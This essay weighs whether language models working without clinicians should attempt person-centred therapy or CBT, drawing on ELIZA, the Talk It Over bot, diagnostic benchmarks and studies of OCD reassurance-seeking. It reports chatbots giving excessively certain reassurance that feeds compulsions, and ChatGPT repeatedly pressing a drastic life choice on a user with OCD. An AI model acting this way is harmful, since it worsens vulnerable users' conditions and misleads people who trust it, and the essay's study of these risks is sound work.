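# Person-centred therapy and CBT delivered by language models without clinical oversight

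## The two therapies and the argument over which suits a language model

Person-centred therapy and cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) are two long-established talking therapies. The American psychologist Carl Rogers developed person-centred therapy in the early 1940s. It is non-directive, which means that the therapist offers empathy, acceptance and genuineness but leaves the choice of topics and techniques to the client. (It is different from "person-centred care" in nursing and medicine.) CBT goes back to the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's work in the 1960s. It is a structured therapy that aims to change symptoms by working on specific thoughts and behaviours, usually with an agenda, exercises and homework. A CBT therapist is fairly directive, choosing or proposing topics and techniques and sometimes giving advice.

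Many people now talk to a language model such as ChatGPT about their problems, with no therapist involved. People disagree about which therapy a model should attempt when it works alone. Some favour person-centred therapy because it requires no diagnosis, which gives the model less to get wrong. Others favour CBT because its steps are explicit enough to write down, check and test. Both sides could be right about the weaknesses of the therapy they reject, in which case neither therapy would be safe.

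### A session of each

A CBT session usually lasts 45 to 60 minutes and follows much the same order whatever the client's problem. The Center for Deployment Psychology's *Staff Perspective* lists the parts: a brief mood check, a bridge from the previous session, an agenda, a review of the last homework, discussion of the agenda items, new homework and a final summary.

An invented client lost his job in the spring and has stopped answering his sister's calls. The CBT therapist asks him to rate his mood, then asks about last week's homework, which was to write down what he thought each time the phone rang. They decide to spend the session on the calls. He reports the thought "She will think I have wasted my life." The therapist asks what evidence he has for it and what else might explain why she keeps ringing. They agree that this week he will write down what he expects her to say, then ring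 her once, for five minutes. The Beck Institute, which trains CBT therapists, calls this an Action Plan. It describes the work in the same order, as collecting information about the problem, looking out for inaccurate or unhelpful thoughts, helping the client evaluate them, and planning a strategy.

The client helps to set the agenda, and the therapist asks for his feedback at the end. But the therapist has had to judge that the calls matter more, for now, than the insomnia the client also mentioned, that the thought about his sister is a distortion and not an accurate reading of an unkind woman, and that five minutes is a small enough step to succeed. These judgements rest on a diagnosis, which assigns the client's difficulties to a recognised disorder, and a case formulation, the therapist's working account of what causes and maintains his problem. The therapist also measures progress at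 every session, with a questionnaire or by asking about mood and functioning.

Judith Beck (2021), in *Cognitive Behavior Therapy*, reminds therapists that new clients do not know they will have to name agenda items, summarise the discussion, remember it, and carry out an Action Plan every day. The structure of the sessions is part of how therapists teach this. Wenzel warns in *Session Structure* that if a therapist runs a few early sessions without much structure, clients may come to think that the main purpose of CBT is to vent.

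In a person-centred session, the same man may start with his sister, or with his father's garden, or say nothing for a while, and the therapist follows his lead. The therapist's main tool is reflection, which means restating the feeling behind what he has said so that he can hear it and correct it. *Accurate Empathy is the Heartbeat of Rogerian Psychotherapy* stresses Rogers's discipline in reflecting only the feelings a client has expressed, not those the therapist merely suspects. If the man says that he can't bear the sound of the phone, the therapist may reflect how unbearable it has become. If the therapist guesses that he is ashamed, the therapist doesn't say so until he expresses shame himself.

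A person-centred therapist will not tell a client whether to ring his sister, even if he asks. Rogers (1946), in *Significant Aspects of Client-Centered Therapy*, told counsellors to refrain from "questioning, probing, blame, interpretation, advice, suggestion, persuasion, reassurance". He also let the client judge how often to meet, which painful subjects to approach and when to stop, and held that the client knows when therapy is complete. The therapist sets a few limits on behaviour, such as the length of the hour, but none on attitudes.

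The person-centred method is apparently harder than it looks. Rogers quotes a young minister who had spent months learning it and wrote of its "Illusion of Simplicity". The minister kept reflecting the content of what people said instead of the feeling, and kept sounding somewhat wooden. Practising the wording did not fix this, and the minister eventually concluded that the problem was the counsellor's own attitude to other people.

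Rogers later reduced the therapy to six conditions, which he held to be necessary and sufficient for change. StatPearls' *Person-Centered Therapy (Rogerian Therapy)* (2023), a medical reference work, gives them in short form, and they amount to this:

1. Therapist and client are in psychological contact.
2. The client is in a state of incongruence: self-image and actual experience do not fit, which leaves the client vulnerable and anxious.
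3. The therapist is congruent, or genuine: what the therapist expresses matches what the therapist inwardly experiences.
4. The therapist has unconditional positive regard for the client, which means accepting the client as a person without judgement, though not agreeing with every belief or plan.
5. The therapist understands the client's own point of view empathically and communicates that understanding.
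6. The client perceives the regard and the understanding.

That list includes no disorder, technique or treatment plan. Rogers had already told an audience of psychiatric staff in 1946 that good therapy does not require diagnostic knowledge or skill, and he admitted that this would sound like blasphemy to many. His examples included a student who was unhappy in her dormitory and needed three interviews, and a young man on the edge of a schizophrenic break who needed thirty. Rogers thought both had gone through recognisably the same process.

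Rogers did not follow the doctrine strictly himself. Hipólito, Nunes and colleagues (2022) found that he used the traditional diagnoses of psychopathology, without apparent discomfort, in works from 1954 to 1977. They also interpret his six conditions as a way of diagnosing the relationship instead of the illness, though Rogers never described them that way. Their interpretation suggests that a therapy can reject diagnosis without rejecting assessment, and the argument over language models depends heavily on that distinction.

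### A model with no clinician behind it

Developers train a language model on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, then train it further to hold a conversation and follow instructions. BACP, a British professional body for counsellors, contrasts these models with early mental health bots such as Woebot and Wysa, which relied on set responses and a standardised form of CBT. (Both have since added AI.) A language model will attempt either therapy on request, or switch between them unprompted, whereas a scripted bot delivers only the therapy its developers wrote into it. Some services mix the two therapies on purpose, and Interalia Magazine's *The Future of AI Therapy* says they do well at both CBT worksheets and "person-centered validation".

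Clinical oversight means that a qualified person assesses the client, monitors the treatment, can intervene in it, and is accountable if the client comes to harm. Assessment includes finding out how serious the difficulty is, whether the treatment suits it and whether anyone is in danger. Monitoring means watching the treatment or reviewing it soon afterwards, and intervening means changing it, stopping it or getting other help. A service can easily have one of these without the others. For example, a company that reads transcripts a month late monitors the treatment too late to intervene, and an app that displays a crisis line relies on the person in crisis to seek help.

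Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the first chatbot, worried about accountability. *The Limits of Computation* quotes him in 1972 on the prospect that no human would any longer be responsible for what the machine says, which would leave people with no basis for challenging it. Many writers on mental health have since proposed that humans and machines share the work, though *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) describes that arrangement as still largely underexplored. The dispute here concerns the simpler case, more ordinary for users of general chatbots, in which no human helps deliver the therapy.

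### The argument for person-centred delivery

Set out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. CBT depends on assessment and case formulation.
2. A language model working alone gets these wrong.
3. Such errors misdirect the treatment.
4. Person-centred therapy does not need assessment or formulation.
5. A language model can supply what person-centred therapy does need.
6. When person-centred therapy fails, it fails more mildly.

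So a model with no clinician behind it should offer person-centred therapy.

The man with the sister illustrates the worry about misdirected treatment. If she really is cruel to him, a model that treats his dread as a distortion will coach him into ringing her, and doing the homework conscientiously will leave him worse off than skipping it. A directive method can lead a client to act on a model's wrong guess. There is also some reason to doubt that models guess well. Stanford researchers who studied language models as therapists pointed out that no tests existed of whether a model can build up a picture of how a client thinks, which it would have to do before showing the client where the thinking had gone wrong. The lack of tests doesn't show that models can't do it, however.

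The argument also has a decent human precedent. Rogers held that a therapist needs no professional psychological knowledge, and that personal qualities and experiential training matter more than intellectual training. StatPearls accordingly describes the therapy as easier than others for nurses and other health workers to deliver, and as a reasonable option where the training and supervision needed for more technical therapies are unavailable. If a nurse with little psychological training can deliver this therapy but not CBT, perhaps a model can too. But the precedent depends on the nurse's qualities as a person, and the comparison is much weaker without them.

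The claim that person-centred therapy needs no assessment is true of conducting the sessions, which don't require a diagnosis, but not of deciding who should have them. StatPearls cites critics who doubt that the therapy works for people who find it hard to talk about themselves or whose illness alters their perception of reality, and adds that it may not suit people with little motivation or little insight into their own emotions. With a human therapist, the first interview or the referral letter identifies these clients almost without anyone planning it. A chatbot's user has no referral letter, so although a model without oversight doesn't need to choose a technique, it must either screen users itself or leave them unscreened.

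The most favourable statement on whether a model can supply the rest is cautious. *Conversational AI and Personal Growth*, a review, says that conversational AI can "in principle" approximate some of Rogers's conditions, and mentions consistent positive regard, non-judgemental engagement and a low-risk space for self-expression. The list omits genuineness, although Rogers insisted that the method "cannot be a trick or a tool" if it is to be effective.

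The argument depends more than it first appears on its last claim, that person-centred therapy fails more mildly. Someone could accept that language models deliver CBT badly and still reject the conclusion, because person-centred therapy might go badly in other ways. Rogers gave a reason to expect milder failure when he claimed that a client will protect himself from panic by ceasing to explore whatever is becoming too painful. If so, a clumsy listener only wastes an hour of the client's time. But Rogers was describing clients whose therapist had created the right psychological atmosphere, so applying his claim to someone typing alone to a language model is an extrapolation.

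### Where the argument has appeared

Nobody appears to have published these six steps as a single argument. They have been published separately, and the oldest is nearly as old as conversational computing.

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the mid-1960s. The program contained nothing specific to therapy. It read its rules from a separate file called a script, and the famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian therapist. ELIZA scanned the user's sentence from left to right for keywords, giving priority to those of higher rank (Weizenbaum, 1966). One rule then split the sentence into pieces, and another put some of the pieces into a stock reply. Given "It seems that you hate me", it found "you" and "me" and inserted the text between them into a template to produce "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it printed a content-free remark or returned to something the user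 had said earlier.

Weizenbaum explained in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967) that he chose a Rogerian therapist because a psychiatric interview is one of the few conversations in which one party is "free to assume the pose of knowing almost nothing of the real world". He later gave an interviewer the example of a psychiatrist who asks a patient to talk about the fishing fleet in San Francisco. The patient assumes that the question has a purpose, not that the psychiatrist is ignorant of fishing.

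This is a claim about appearances, though people sometimes read it as an early version of the claim that person-centred therapy needs less from a machine. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum was trying to build a platform for research into how people interpret and misinterpret a machine in conversation, not a chatbot, let alone a therapist. He needed a setting in which the program's ignorance would not spoil the illusion of understanding. Such a setting also hides that ignorance from a client. If a CBT program misunderstands the man with the sister, it will probably propose something odd and he may notice. The Rogerian script is less safe in this respect, because a program that only reflects can misunderstand him for weeks without the mistake coming to light.

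The result worried Weizenbaum, who wrote that short exposures to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Some doctors were keener. *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966) proposed using computers for treatment, and eMHIC, a digital mental health network, quotes a 1966 proposal from three psychiatrists in the same journal that one system could handle several hundred patients an hour. Under that proposal, the human therapist would still help design and operate the system.

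The closest thing to a working test of the idea was Talk It Over (TIO), a chatbot started by a group of volunteers in Britain in 2018, which had passed 10,000 users by 2020. Its first three builders were current or former volunteers with Samaritans, a charity that offers emotional support to people in distress. They modelled the bot on the charity's style of listening, which resembles Rogers's. One of them, Sanjay, described the project on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about doing good with limited resources. The bot found users through Google advertisements shown to people who searched for phrases like "I'm feeling depressed". It asked them to rate their mood from 1 to 10, made them click to acknowledge that they were talking to a simple bot, and let them write freely. It gave no advice. It chose replies by matching strings of text, without machine learning, and used lines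 such as "I hear you" when nothing matched. An early prototype posed as a cat, partly to explain why its replies were so simple. Weizenbaum had given his program a persona for a similar reason.

Average mood rose by 0.3 to 0.99 points over a conversation, depending on the version. This is some evidence that the bot did not, on average, leave people feeling worse straight away. It is weak evidence of anything more, because only about 3,300 users gave a final rating, the final question reminded them of their first answer, and there was no comparison group.

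The volunteers chose listening over CBT mainly for reasons other than safety. Sanjay cites their background with Samaritans, a demand for listeners that the charity could not meet, and a wish to produce evidence about what a listener should say. He also acknowledges the main objection, that the evidence for the Samaritans approach is "substantially less strong than CBT". A commenter named Kris, who writes about treating patients, thought it a mistake to compare the evidence for whole approaches, since what helps depends on the person's diagnosis or on the process that keeps the problem going. The bot worked by letting people express what was on their minds, which Kris thought might harm someone prone to worry or rumination. Kris would not recommend it to patients with generalised anxiety disorder or dependent personality traits, but allowed that it could still be great for most people. Sanjay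 replied that the bot could take in standard questionnaires for depression and anxiety "and adapt accordingly". This is a sensible reply, but it brings back the assessment that a person-centred bot was supposed to do without.

A writer in Prospect, a British magazine, later described an experience close to what Kris feared. The writer, who has obsessive-compulsive disorder, discussed it with ChatGPT and was drawn to the sympathetic tone, but in time saw that the conversations were enabling rumination, the habit that needed to stop. This is one person's account of a general chatbot not set up as a Rogerian therapist, so it can't show how often this happens. But it is evidence against assuming that sympathetic listening is harmless when it doesn't help.

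Sanjay's post also gives an example of how the safest response can depend on which risk is considered. A caller describes some health problems. The listener could tell the caller to see a doctor, ask how the caller would feel about seeing one, or ask how the caller feels about the health problems. Sanjay writes that Samaritans would most likely consider the first response too directive and the last one safe, at least with respect to the risk of being directive. But if the caller has a treatable illness and hasn't thought of seeing a doctor, the first response may well be physically safer than the last.

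The clearest institutional endorsement of a non-directive style comes from the National Counselling & Psychotherapy Society (NCPS), which represents over 18,500 therapists in the UK. Its press release, *First blueprint to make AI mental health tools*, sets out six principles for AI tools, which should be time-bound, "supportive not directive", adjunctive to therapy, transparent about their limits, respectful of the user's autonomy, and safeguarded by clear escalation to human help. The society is not endorsing person-centred therapy from a model with no clinician, although the second principle on its own resembles the conclusion of the argument above. By "adjunctive" it means that the tool supplements therapy and does not replace it. It denies that AI can offer the trust, reciprocity and attunement on which it thinks effective therapy rests. It thinks AI can offer psychoeducation, journaling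 prompts and general advice, which are closer to a CBT workbook than to Rogers's practice.

### The case for CBT's structure

People who would rather see a model deliver CBT argue that CBT tells the therapist what to do, so a developer can write it down. The other side treats this same feature as a liability. Newman and colleagues built a computer program in 1996 to complement CBT for panic disorder. According to the Psychotherapy Bulletin, their reasons were that CBT had a structured protocol that could be programmed interactively, and that most of the change came from homework outside the sessions. If much of the benefit comes from homework, less of it depends on whether the therapist is genuine.

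A written procedure also gives an auditor something to check. A reviewer can read the transcript of a supposed CBT session and see whether it included a mood check, a review of last week's homework, and a plan for next week that followed from the discussion. Clinicians already do this for human therapists with the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, which trained raters use to score how competently someone conducted a CBT session. *Scaling Therapy Supervision* (2026) is about using language models to check fidelity, meaning how closely a session keeps to the therapy it claims to be. If that works, software could screen far more sessions than human raters could read. A reviewer of a person-centred transcript can count the questions and the pieces of advice, but the transcript does not contain the therapist's attitude, which Rogers considered the active ingredient.

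Advocates of structure tend to overlook that a session can be faithful to CBT, with every component in the right order, and still treat the wrong problem. The auditor of the man's session would see a thought identified, evidence weighed and a phone call planned, and would rate it highly whether or not his sister was cruel. An audit catches a model that does CBT badly, but a mistaken formulation in well-delivered CBT is much harder to catch because the reviewer would have to know the client.

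The case for CBT is easier to defend on testing. Researchers can run a trial of a treatment only if they can say what the treatment was, and Sanjay agrees with his critics on this. He describes CBT as closer to a uniform intervention and says Rogerian and existential therapies have no clear "playbook", which he thinks is why evidence for them is thin. He hoped that a scripted bot would make a Rogerian style uniform enough to study. A language model writes each reply afresh, so it loses some of that uniformity, but this is also a problem for CBT delivered by a model.

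CBT also has a crude way of detecting when a client is getting worse. The client reports mood or symptoms at every session, so even a program with no clinician behind it would have a record of scores, and worsening scores would show that something was wrong. Person-centred therapy has no such routine and leaves the client to judge how things are going, which a client who is getting worse may be badly placed to do. The scores are only useful if someone or something responds to them, which again raises the question of oversight.

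CBT is also meant to become unnecessary. The Beck Institute says the goal is to teach clients to be their own therapists, and many clients improve significantly within eight to ten sessions. A sympathetic listener that never tires or ends the session gives people little reason to leave. The TIO volunteers worried that users would come to depend on the bot, and deliberately did nothing to encourage return visits.

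Some of the strongest objections to person-centred therapy by machine come from person-centred therapists. Imogen Mayhew, who practises the therapy in Guildford, distinguishes apps that teach skills from apps that imitate a talking relationship, and as a humanistic practitioner finds the imitations more troubling. In Counselling Directory's *AI therapy*, she discusses an app that advertises itself as free of judgement because no human is involved. She argues that non-judgement from another person can be transformative, but means nothing from a thing that cannot feel. She thinks a safe, evidence-based app grounded in self-help CBT is most likely possible, given more research. SonderMind's blog post *Could Mental Health AI Push Therapy Back to Its Roots?* likewise holds that nobody can automate the skills behind relational therapies, such as attunement and the repair of a strained relationship,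 though the company sells access to human therapists and so has an interest in that conclusion. *Waiting for a digital therapist* agrees that psychotherapy is first of all a relationship between persons, but suggests treating this as a challenge for future systems rather than an insurmountable obstacle.

These objections have less bearing on safety than they first seem to. If Mayhew is right, a model cannot deliver person-centred therapy, and an app that claims to do so is misleading people, but a user could still come away unharmed, perhaps even a little comforted. Her more damaging objection is practical. Whether the empathy is real won't matter to some users but will matter a great deal to others, and an app has no practitioner to assess which is true of each user. That objection applies equally to a CBT app.

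### "Safer than CBT" and "safe"

Even if every step held, the six-step argument would show only that person-centred therapy is safer than CBT when an unsupervised model delivers it, not that it is safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model doing CBT leaves 40 in every 10,000 users seriously worse off and a model doing person-centred therapy leaves 20. The person-centred model would be twice as safe, but it would still leave 20 people seriously worse off with no clinician to notice. The argument for CBT has the same gap, because CBT could be easier to audit and the audit could still show that it is dangerous.

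The standard of comparison also shifts. Sanjay's prototype only had to outperform the engaged tone that a caller hears when every Samaritans line is busy, not a human listener. That standard is fair for someone with no other help but wrong for someone who would otherwise have seen a doctor, and a chatbot cannot reliably distinguish between the two.

Some requirements apply whichever therapy is used. The Stanford researchers treat the ability to recognise and de-escalate a crisis as the bare minimum for anyone offering therapeutic care, and found that the models in their experiments did not meet it. A trial comparing the two therapies could show which does less harm on average, but it could not establish that either meets that minimum, because both might fall below it.

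## How CBT depends on assessment and case formulation

The argument for person-centred delivery starts from the claim that CBT depends on assessment and case formulation. CBT therapists do usually rely on both, but CBT can work with less diagnosis than this claim implies.

Another invented client is a woman who, while waiting for a train, pictures herself pushing the stranger in front of her onto the track. The picture horrifies her, and she has had it most mornings since the winter. One evening she asks a chatbot whether having this thought means she is dangerous. She has undiagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD). People with OCD have obsessions, which are unwanted and distressing thoughts, images or urges, and compulsions, which are things they do to relieve the distress. One of her compulsions is asking for reassurance.

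### From intake to review

A CBT therapist would put off answering her question. At intake, the therapist would ask how often the picture comes, what she does in response, what she has stopped doing because of it, and whether any part of her wants to push someone. The last question helps to distinguish an obsession from an intention. The therapist also learns from more than her answers, including how she looks when she describes the platform, a letter from her doctor, notes from earlier treatment, and perhaps a remark from her husband that she asks him the same thing ten times a day.

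A text-only model has only what she types. It could ask her the same questions in text, but models tend to skip ahead. *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy* describes an unadapted model talking to a simulated patient whose morning routine included washing their hands 20 times. The model immediately told the patient that this was OCD and began giving tips before finding out much else. The diagnosis was right, but the model had done almost none of the work that should come before and after it.

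A therapist uses a diagnosis of OCD to identify which group of people the woman resembles, and a formulation to explain why her problem keeps going. One possible formulation is that she takes the picture as a sign that she could act on it, so she stands against the back wall of the platform and asks her husband whether she is a bad person. When nothing terrible happens, she credits the wall and her husband's answer, and the next picture frightens her just as much. The patient who washes has the same diagnosis but needs a different formulation, while someone without OCD who keeps asking doctors about a harmless mole might need one much like the woman's.

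Therapists then choose a protocol, a written course of treatment for a type of problem. *A Preliminary Evaluation of Transdiagnostic Group Metacognitive Therapy* notes that CBT often uses separate protocols for generalised anxiety, OCD, post-traumatic stress and depression, each usually based on its own model of what maintains the disorder. A mistake at intake therefore carries through to the treatment.

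Review gives the therapist a chance to catch the mistake. If the woman practises all week and is no less afraid, the therapist can ask whether she has been seeking reassurance from someone else. Her mood ratings could easily mislead a model that relies on them, because the relief from reassurance would lift her mood at the end of each conversation while her disorder got worse. A user like her would have counted as a success on Talk It Over's mood ratings.

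A model that keeps past conversations has one advantage over a therapist at review. It has an exact count of how often the client has asked for reassurance, whereas a therapist depends on the client's memory and candour. *Reassurance Robots* (Barkhuff, 2026) suggests that designers could build on this by having chatbots stop answering a question that a user keeps repeating.

### How accurately models diagnose

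Language models recall the diagnostic criteria well but have the most difficulty when a case could fit more than one disorder. *MentalBench* (2026) tested 22 models on 24,750 synthetic cases covering 23 disorders. The researchers worked with a psychiatrist to turn the criteria in DSM-5, the American diagnostic manual, into explicit rules, then had language models write cases to fit them. Every case came with four possible diagnoses.

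Some cases were complete clinical descriptions, and some were patients' own accounts with details missing. In others, the evidence fitted two disorders, and the correct answer was to name both. In the rest, an extra detail ruled out one of the two. The table gives the percentage of cases that four of the models got exactly right.

| Model | Complete description | Patient's partial account | Two diagnoses still fit | One detail decides | Overall |
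|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.3 | 91.2 | 15.0 | 74.8 | 62.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 94.4 | 90.4 | 22.5 | 70.3 | 62.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9 | 88.2 | 35.2 | 59.8 | 59.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 85.3 | 84.2 | 54.2 | 28.6 | 47.1 |

The larger models lost under four points on average when accounts were incomplete, but ambiguity hurt them far more. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall score, yet it gave the right pair of diagnoses in only 15% of the cases where two still fitted. The proprietary models mostly settled on one diagnosis too early, while open models such as Qwen tended to keep diagnoses that the evidence had ruled out. All the models did well on cases decided by a single detail when the prompt told them to pick exactly one answer. They therefore seem able to apply the rules, but to need the prompt to specify how many diagnoses to look for.

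When the evidence fits two disorders, a clinician has reason to ask another question. The models in the benchmark couldn't ask any, so their scores may understate how well they could do in conversation. The scores may also overstate it, because someone had already collected the relevant facts and narrowed the possible diagnoses to four.

Results also depend on how specific the diagnosis has to be. *Patterns vs. Patients*, a 2025 paper on personality disorders, cites earlier work in which models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 reached up to 85% accuracy at detecting whether a disorder was present, with large differences between datasets. In *MentalSeek-Dx* (2026), which tested 18 models, Qwen3-Max chose the right category of disorder 83% of the time but the right disorder only 53% of the time. A therapist choosing between protocols usually needs to know the specific disorder. Medical training did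 not reliably help. ClinicalGPT-R1, a medical model, chose the right category in 36% of cases, 11 points below the general model it was built on.

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Coifman, 2026) examined why models miss disorders when they screen patients' narratives. Accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.86 across models and tasks. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, never rose above 0.38. This measure is harder to inflate than accuracy when most people in a sample are healthy. The models leaned towards a positive result when a narrative described impaired functioning and away from one when it described protective circumstances, even if the symptoms were there in the text. The woman on the platform might well mention a good marriage and a job she likes, and a model could then give her symptoms too little weight.

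OCD is a partial exception. In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested ChatGPT-4, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 on short written cases of OCD and other disorders. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports that the models identified OCD more accurately than medical and mental health professionals, doctoral students and clergy did. This is evidence that models can recognise the disorder. But Kim and colleagues asked the models to identify a disorder, and the woman on the platform has asked a different question.

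Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies, and the newer models may do better on the same tests. But better scores would be weak evidence that a model investigates when a user hasn't asked for a diagnosis.

### How well models write formulations

There is much less evidence on formulation. In *AI meets psychology*, Tan, Cervin and colleagues (2025) gave seven models 12 tasks on each of three published cases (depression, social anxiety and burnout), starting with a formulation. Five clinical psychologists rated the answers without knowing which model wrote them, on a scale from 1 (unacceptable) through 3 (acceptable) to 5 (very appropriate). Average scores for formulation ranged from 2.60 for Microsoft Copilot to 2.93 for ChatGPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus.

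The psychologists complained that the models listed biological, psychological and social factors without explaining how these combined to produce the client's problem. The models also assumed trauma or attachment problems without evidence from the case. The treatment plans had similar faults. Some suggested six questionnaires at every session, and some had the client processing trauma before learning to manage strong emotions. One psychologist thought the models were using a generic CBT plan instead of working from a formulation. The simulated first sessions scored lowest, between 2.13 and 2.60, and left out consent and risk assessment.

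These ratings deserve only modest weight. The models date from July 2024, and several newer generations have replaced them. The raters scored no formulations by human psychologists, so no one can say whether 2.93 is worse than ordinary practice. They also barely agreed with one another, with an intraclass correlation of 0.023, where 1 is perfect agreement. This may be partly because the answers were similar in quality, which lowers the statistic, but the raters also differed consistently in how strict they were. The prompts came from someone who claimed to be a psychologist and supplied a finished case description, which is easier to work from than a distressed stranger's first message.

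The disagreement is a problem for people who favour CBT for being easy to check. If five psychologists can't agree whether a formulation is acceptable, there is no obvious standard for an automated audit to apply.

### What the woman on the platform needs

Suppose the model treats her message as ordinary worry. It might reply that thoughts are not actions, that many people have thoughts like this, and that her horror suggests she would never do it. This reply is reasonable and would help most people who asked once. She feels better for an hour, then wonders whether she described the thought accurately, and asks again.

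Or the model might use a standard CBT technique and ask what evidence she has that she would push someone. That question made sense with the unemployed man and his sister, but the woman may start searching her memory for signs of violence and repeat the search every time the picture returns. If she does, the model has taught her a new compulsion. CBT for OCD does address thoughts, but it usually focuses on what she believes having the thought means. Arguing about the odds that she will act on it is much closer to reassurance.

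The treatment with the most support is exposure and response prevention (ERP), in which the client deliberately faces whatever sets off the obsession and resists the compulsion. The woman would stand in her usual place on the platform, let the picture come, and ask no one about it afterwards. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* (Zaboski, Sugino and King, 2026) explains the current theory of why this works. She expects a disaster, the disaster doesn't happen, and the mismatch creates a new memory of safety that competes with the old fear. This requires her to stay uncertain long enough to find out what happens, and a comforting answer ends the uncertainty too soon.

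Husbands get tired of giving reassurance and friends eventually object, but a chatbot answers at once, as often as she likes, and she can rephrase the question until the reply fits her exact fear. Zaboski and colleagues note that when relatives take part in a patient's rituals, symptoms often worsen and treatment often works less well. They infer that a chatbot could do the same damage, but acknowledge that no study has yet tested whether reassurance from AI weakens the learning ERP depends on.

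There is better evidence that models supply the reassurance. *Dynamics of Reassurance-Seeking in Human–LLM Interaction* (Wang, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, tested four recent models on 360 reassurance-seeking posts from Reddit. Replies were excessively certain in 68% of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 82% for GPT-5.4, 96% for Gemma 4 and 98% for Qwen 3.6. Claude pointed out the reassurance-seeking pattern to the user in 38% of its replies, and the others did so in roughly 20%. GPT-5.4 scored all the replies, including its own. The posts covered careers and relationships as well as health, so many of their writers may not have had OCD.

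One of Wang's examples shows how hard such replies are to score. A 21-year-old terrified of ALS, a fatal nerve disease, asked for reassurance that thinking about it could not cause it. GPT-5.4 correctly said that it could not, and the scoring counted the answer as excessive certainty. That answer helps someone who simply wants to know, but it reinforces the compulsion of someone who has asked repeatedly. The model can't tell which effect its answer will have without knowing something about the person, which is the information an assessment gathers.

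Barkhuff analysed 100 posts about AI from a Reddit forum on OCD. In 31 of them, people described using AI for a compulsion: to get reassurance, to confess, or to have decisions made. Several had turned to a chatbot to spare their families. One suspected that friends thought the OCD had improved because they were no longer being asked the questions. Another said ChatGPT had refused to keep reassuring them, while someone else said a chatbot had encouraged their compulsions. People who post on an OCD forum usually know or suspect that they have the disorder, but Barkhuff cites an estimate that up to 75% of cases in the United States are undetected or undiagnosed. Users who don't know they have OCD can't warn the model about it.

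People may seek reassurance from a chatbot even when they know that doing so is a compulsion. The Prospect writer whose rumination grew worse with ChatGPT had already been treated for OCD and knew that seeking reassurance online was a compulsion. The writer's therapist had retired, and ChatGPT's warmth was calming after a panic attack, so the writer kept returning to it for weeks. ChatGPT then repeatedly recommended a drastic life choice that the writer didn't want to make. By then the writer trusted it almost as a professional, and the advice brought on a meltdown. The writer stopped using the chatbot and emailed a new therapist. This is a single case, and we can't know how those weeks would have gone without ChatGPT, but clinicians report something similar. Elias Aboujaoude, a psychiatrist who runs an OCD clinic at Stanford, told Crisis Now that general chatbots may be reinforcing anxious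 tendencies his patients already had.

### What a listening model would do for her

On this point, a model that followed Rogers strictly would do better than the one that reassures, since his rules forbid reassurance. It would reflect how frightening it is for her to have such a picture in her head, and leave the question of danger unanswered. It also wouldn't ask her to weigh the evidence, which is the wrong technique here.

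It would also leave her without an effective treatment. ERP requires someone to propose that she do what she least wants to do, and a strictly non-directive listener wouldn't propose it. She might talk for months, feeling understood, without learning that a treatment exists. Barkhuff notes that the average gap between the first symptoms of OCD and diagnosis is often more than ten years, so such a delay is a realistic risk.

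Confession is a common compulsion in OCD, in which the person admits to a thought or deed in order to hear, or feel, that it is acceptable. A listener who receives every confession warmly and without judgement may satisfy the compulsion even without offering any reassurance. Sheppard Pratt, a psychiatric hospital in Maryland, lists compulsive "talking about it" among the things that AI makes too easy on its page about AI and OCD, and warns that telling people their intrusive thoughts are normal can easily turn into reassurance. A human person-centred therapist could make the same mistake, but only during appointments, whereas the model is available every time an intrusive thought returns.

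In practice, few models would keep to Rogers's rule. A model asked to be warm and accepting will probably tell her at some point that she is not a bad person. Whether it is delivering person-centred therapy or CBT, a model is likely to fail her by giving almost the same reassurance.

### Whether CBT needs a diagnosis

CBT researchers, too, have doubts about matching protocols to diagnoses, because many clients have more than one disorder. *A Preliminary Evaluation of Transdiagnostic Group Metacognitive Therapy* cites a study of people whose main problem was an anxiety or mood disorder. About 57% had another disorder at the time, and 81% had had one at some point in their lives. A therapist who uses a separate protocol for each disorder has to decide which disorder to treat first.

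Transdiagnostic CBT avoids the choice by treating several disorders with one method, aimed at what they have in common. In the unified versions, all clients typically go through the same modules in the same order. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of transdiagnostic cognitive behavioural therapies* (Schaeuffele, Meine and colleagues, 2024) pooled 53 randomised trials of unified treatments with 6,705 participants. Nine comparisons tested unified treatment directly against CBT for a specific disorder. The difference was g = 0.09 for both depression and anxiety, where g is measured in standard deviations and 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. Both differences favoured the unified treatment, but neither was statistically significant (95% confidence intervals −0.07 to 0.25 for depression and −0.01 to 0.20 for anxiety). On average, then, people seem to lose little or nothing by receiving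 the general version.

This weakens the case against CBT delivery by a model. If one fixed course works about as well as a course chosen for the disorder, a model that confuses panic disorder with social anxiety may do little harm. The meta-analysis suggests that an individual formulation, which defenders of CBT often say matters more than a diagnostic label, may also matter less than they think. Schaeuffele and colleagues deliberately excluded treatments tailored to each client, and the uniform treatments still did well. Someone has to fill in the modules with the client's details, though. A lesson on facing feared situations is of no use until the client or therapist has worked out which situations the client avoids and what she does to feel safe in them.

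Each trial specified which diagnoses it would include, so participants had gone through some form of assessment before the first module, and the trials don't show that CBT can do without it. There is little evidence on OCD in particular. One American trial with 223 participants included it alongside panic disorder, generalised anxiety and social anxiety, but the meta-analysis pooled scores for depression and anxiety, so it doesn't support conclusions about single diagnoses. It also didn't systematically examine deterioration, which makes it better evidence of whether transdiagnostic CBT works than of whom it might harm. A model could teach the woman on the platform every module correctly and still undo the benefit by answering her question each evening.

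### Whether person-centred therapy can do without assessment

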